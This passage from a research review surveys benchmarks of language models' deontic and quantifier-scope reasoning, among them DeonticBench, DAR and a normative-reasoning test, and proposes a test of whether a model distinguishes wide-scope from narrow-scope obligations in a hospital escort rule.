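Other projects translate rules into Prolog, a programming language with no built-in obligation operator. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) does this for traffic rules, and in one stage the model adds background knowledge that the text leaves out. For a hospital rule, someone would have to check whether each addition was a definition or just a fact that happens to be true today.

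*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. Models could answer directly or translate the law and the facts of the case into a Prolog program. The best score on the hardest tax calculations was 44.4%. Many of the programs ran without error but gave the wrong answer, so a program that runs may still misstate the rule. In a follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), models could look up parts of the law as they needed them. This improved on the best earlier results for some tasks, but weaker models often did worse on calculations.

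In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested inferences with "must" and "may". With one worked example per pattern, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 97% of the one-premise problems and 92% of the syllogisms. The models tended to accept Ross's inference, which is valid in standard deontic logic (SDL). The benchmark labels it invalid because people reject it, so a model that follows SDL is marked wrong on this item.

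The syllogisms involve scope but don't test it. In one, all first-year students are required to submit assignments, Mia isn't required to, and the conclusion is that she isn't a first-year student. This is labeled valid in the benchmark, which is correct only on the narrow reading. If the rule has wide scope, Mia might be a first-year student who ought not to be one, and who submits nothing in the ideal worlds. A model that rejected the inference for this reason would get a lower score.

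Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested scope, but with two quantifiers and no "ought". They put sentences like "Every child climbed a tree" and "A child climbed every tree" after stories that fitted one reading or the other, and measured how predictable the sentences were to seven small, older models. The sentences were mostly more predictable after stories that fitted the reading where "every" takes scope over "a", whichever word came first. People usually prefer the reading that follows the word order.

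None of these studies tests whether a model can distinguish O∀x(Patient(x) → Escorted(x)) from ∀x(Patient(x) → O Escorted(x)). Most also used models from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates may not apply to newer ones. The two tests for the escort rule could show whether a model makes this distinction. A researcher could describe Ada, who is a patient, and Ben, whom the hospital wrongly turned away, and ask a model which of them the rule entitles to an escort. The model would then translate the rule into a formula, and a prover could check whether the formula gives the same answers.
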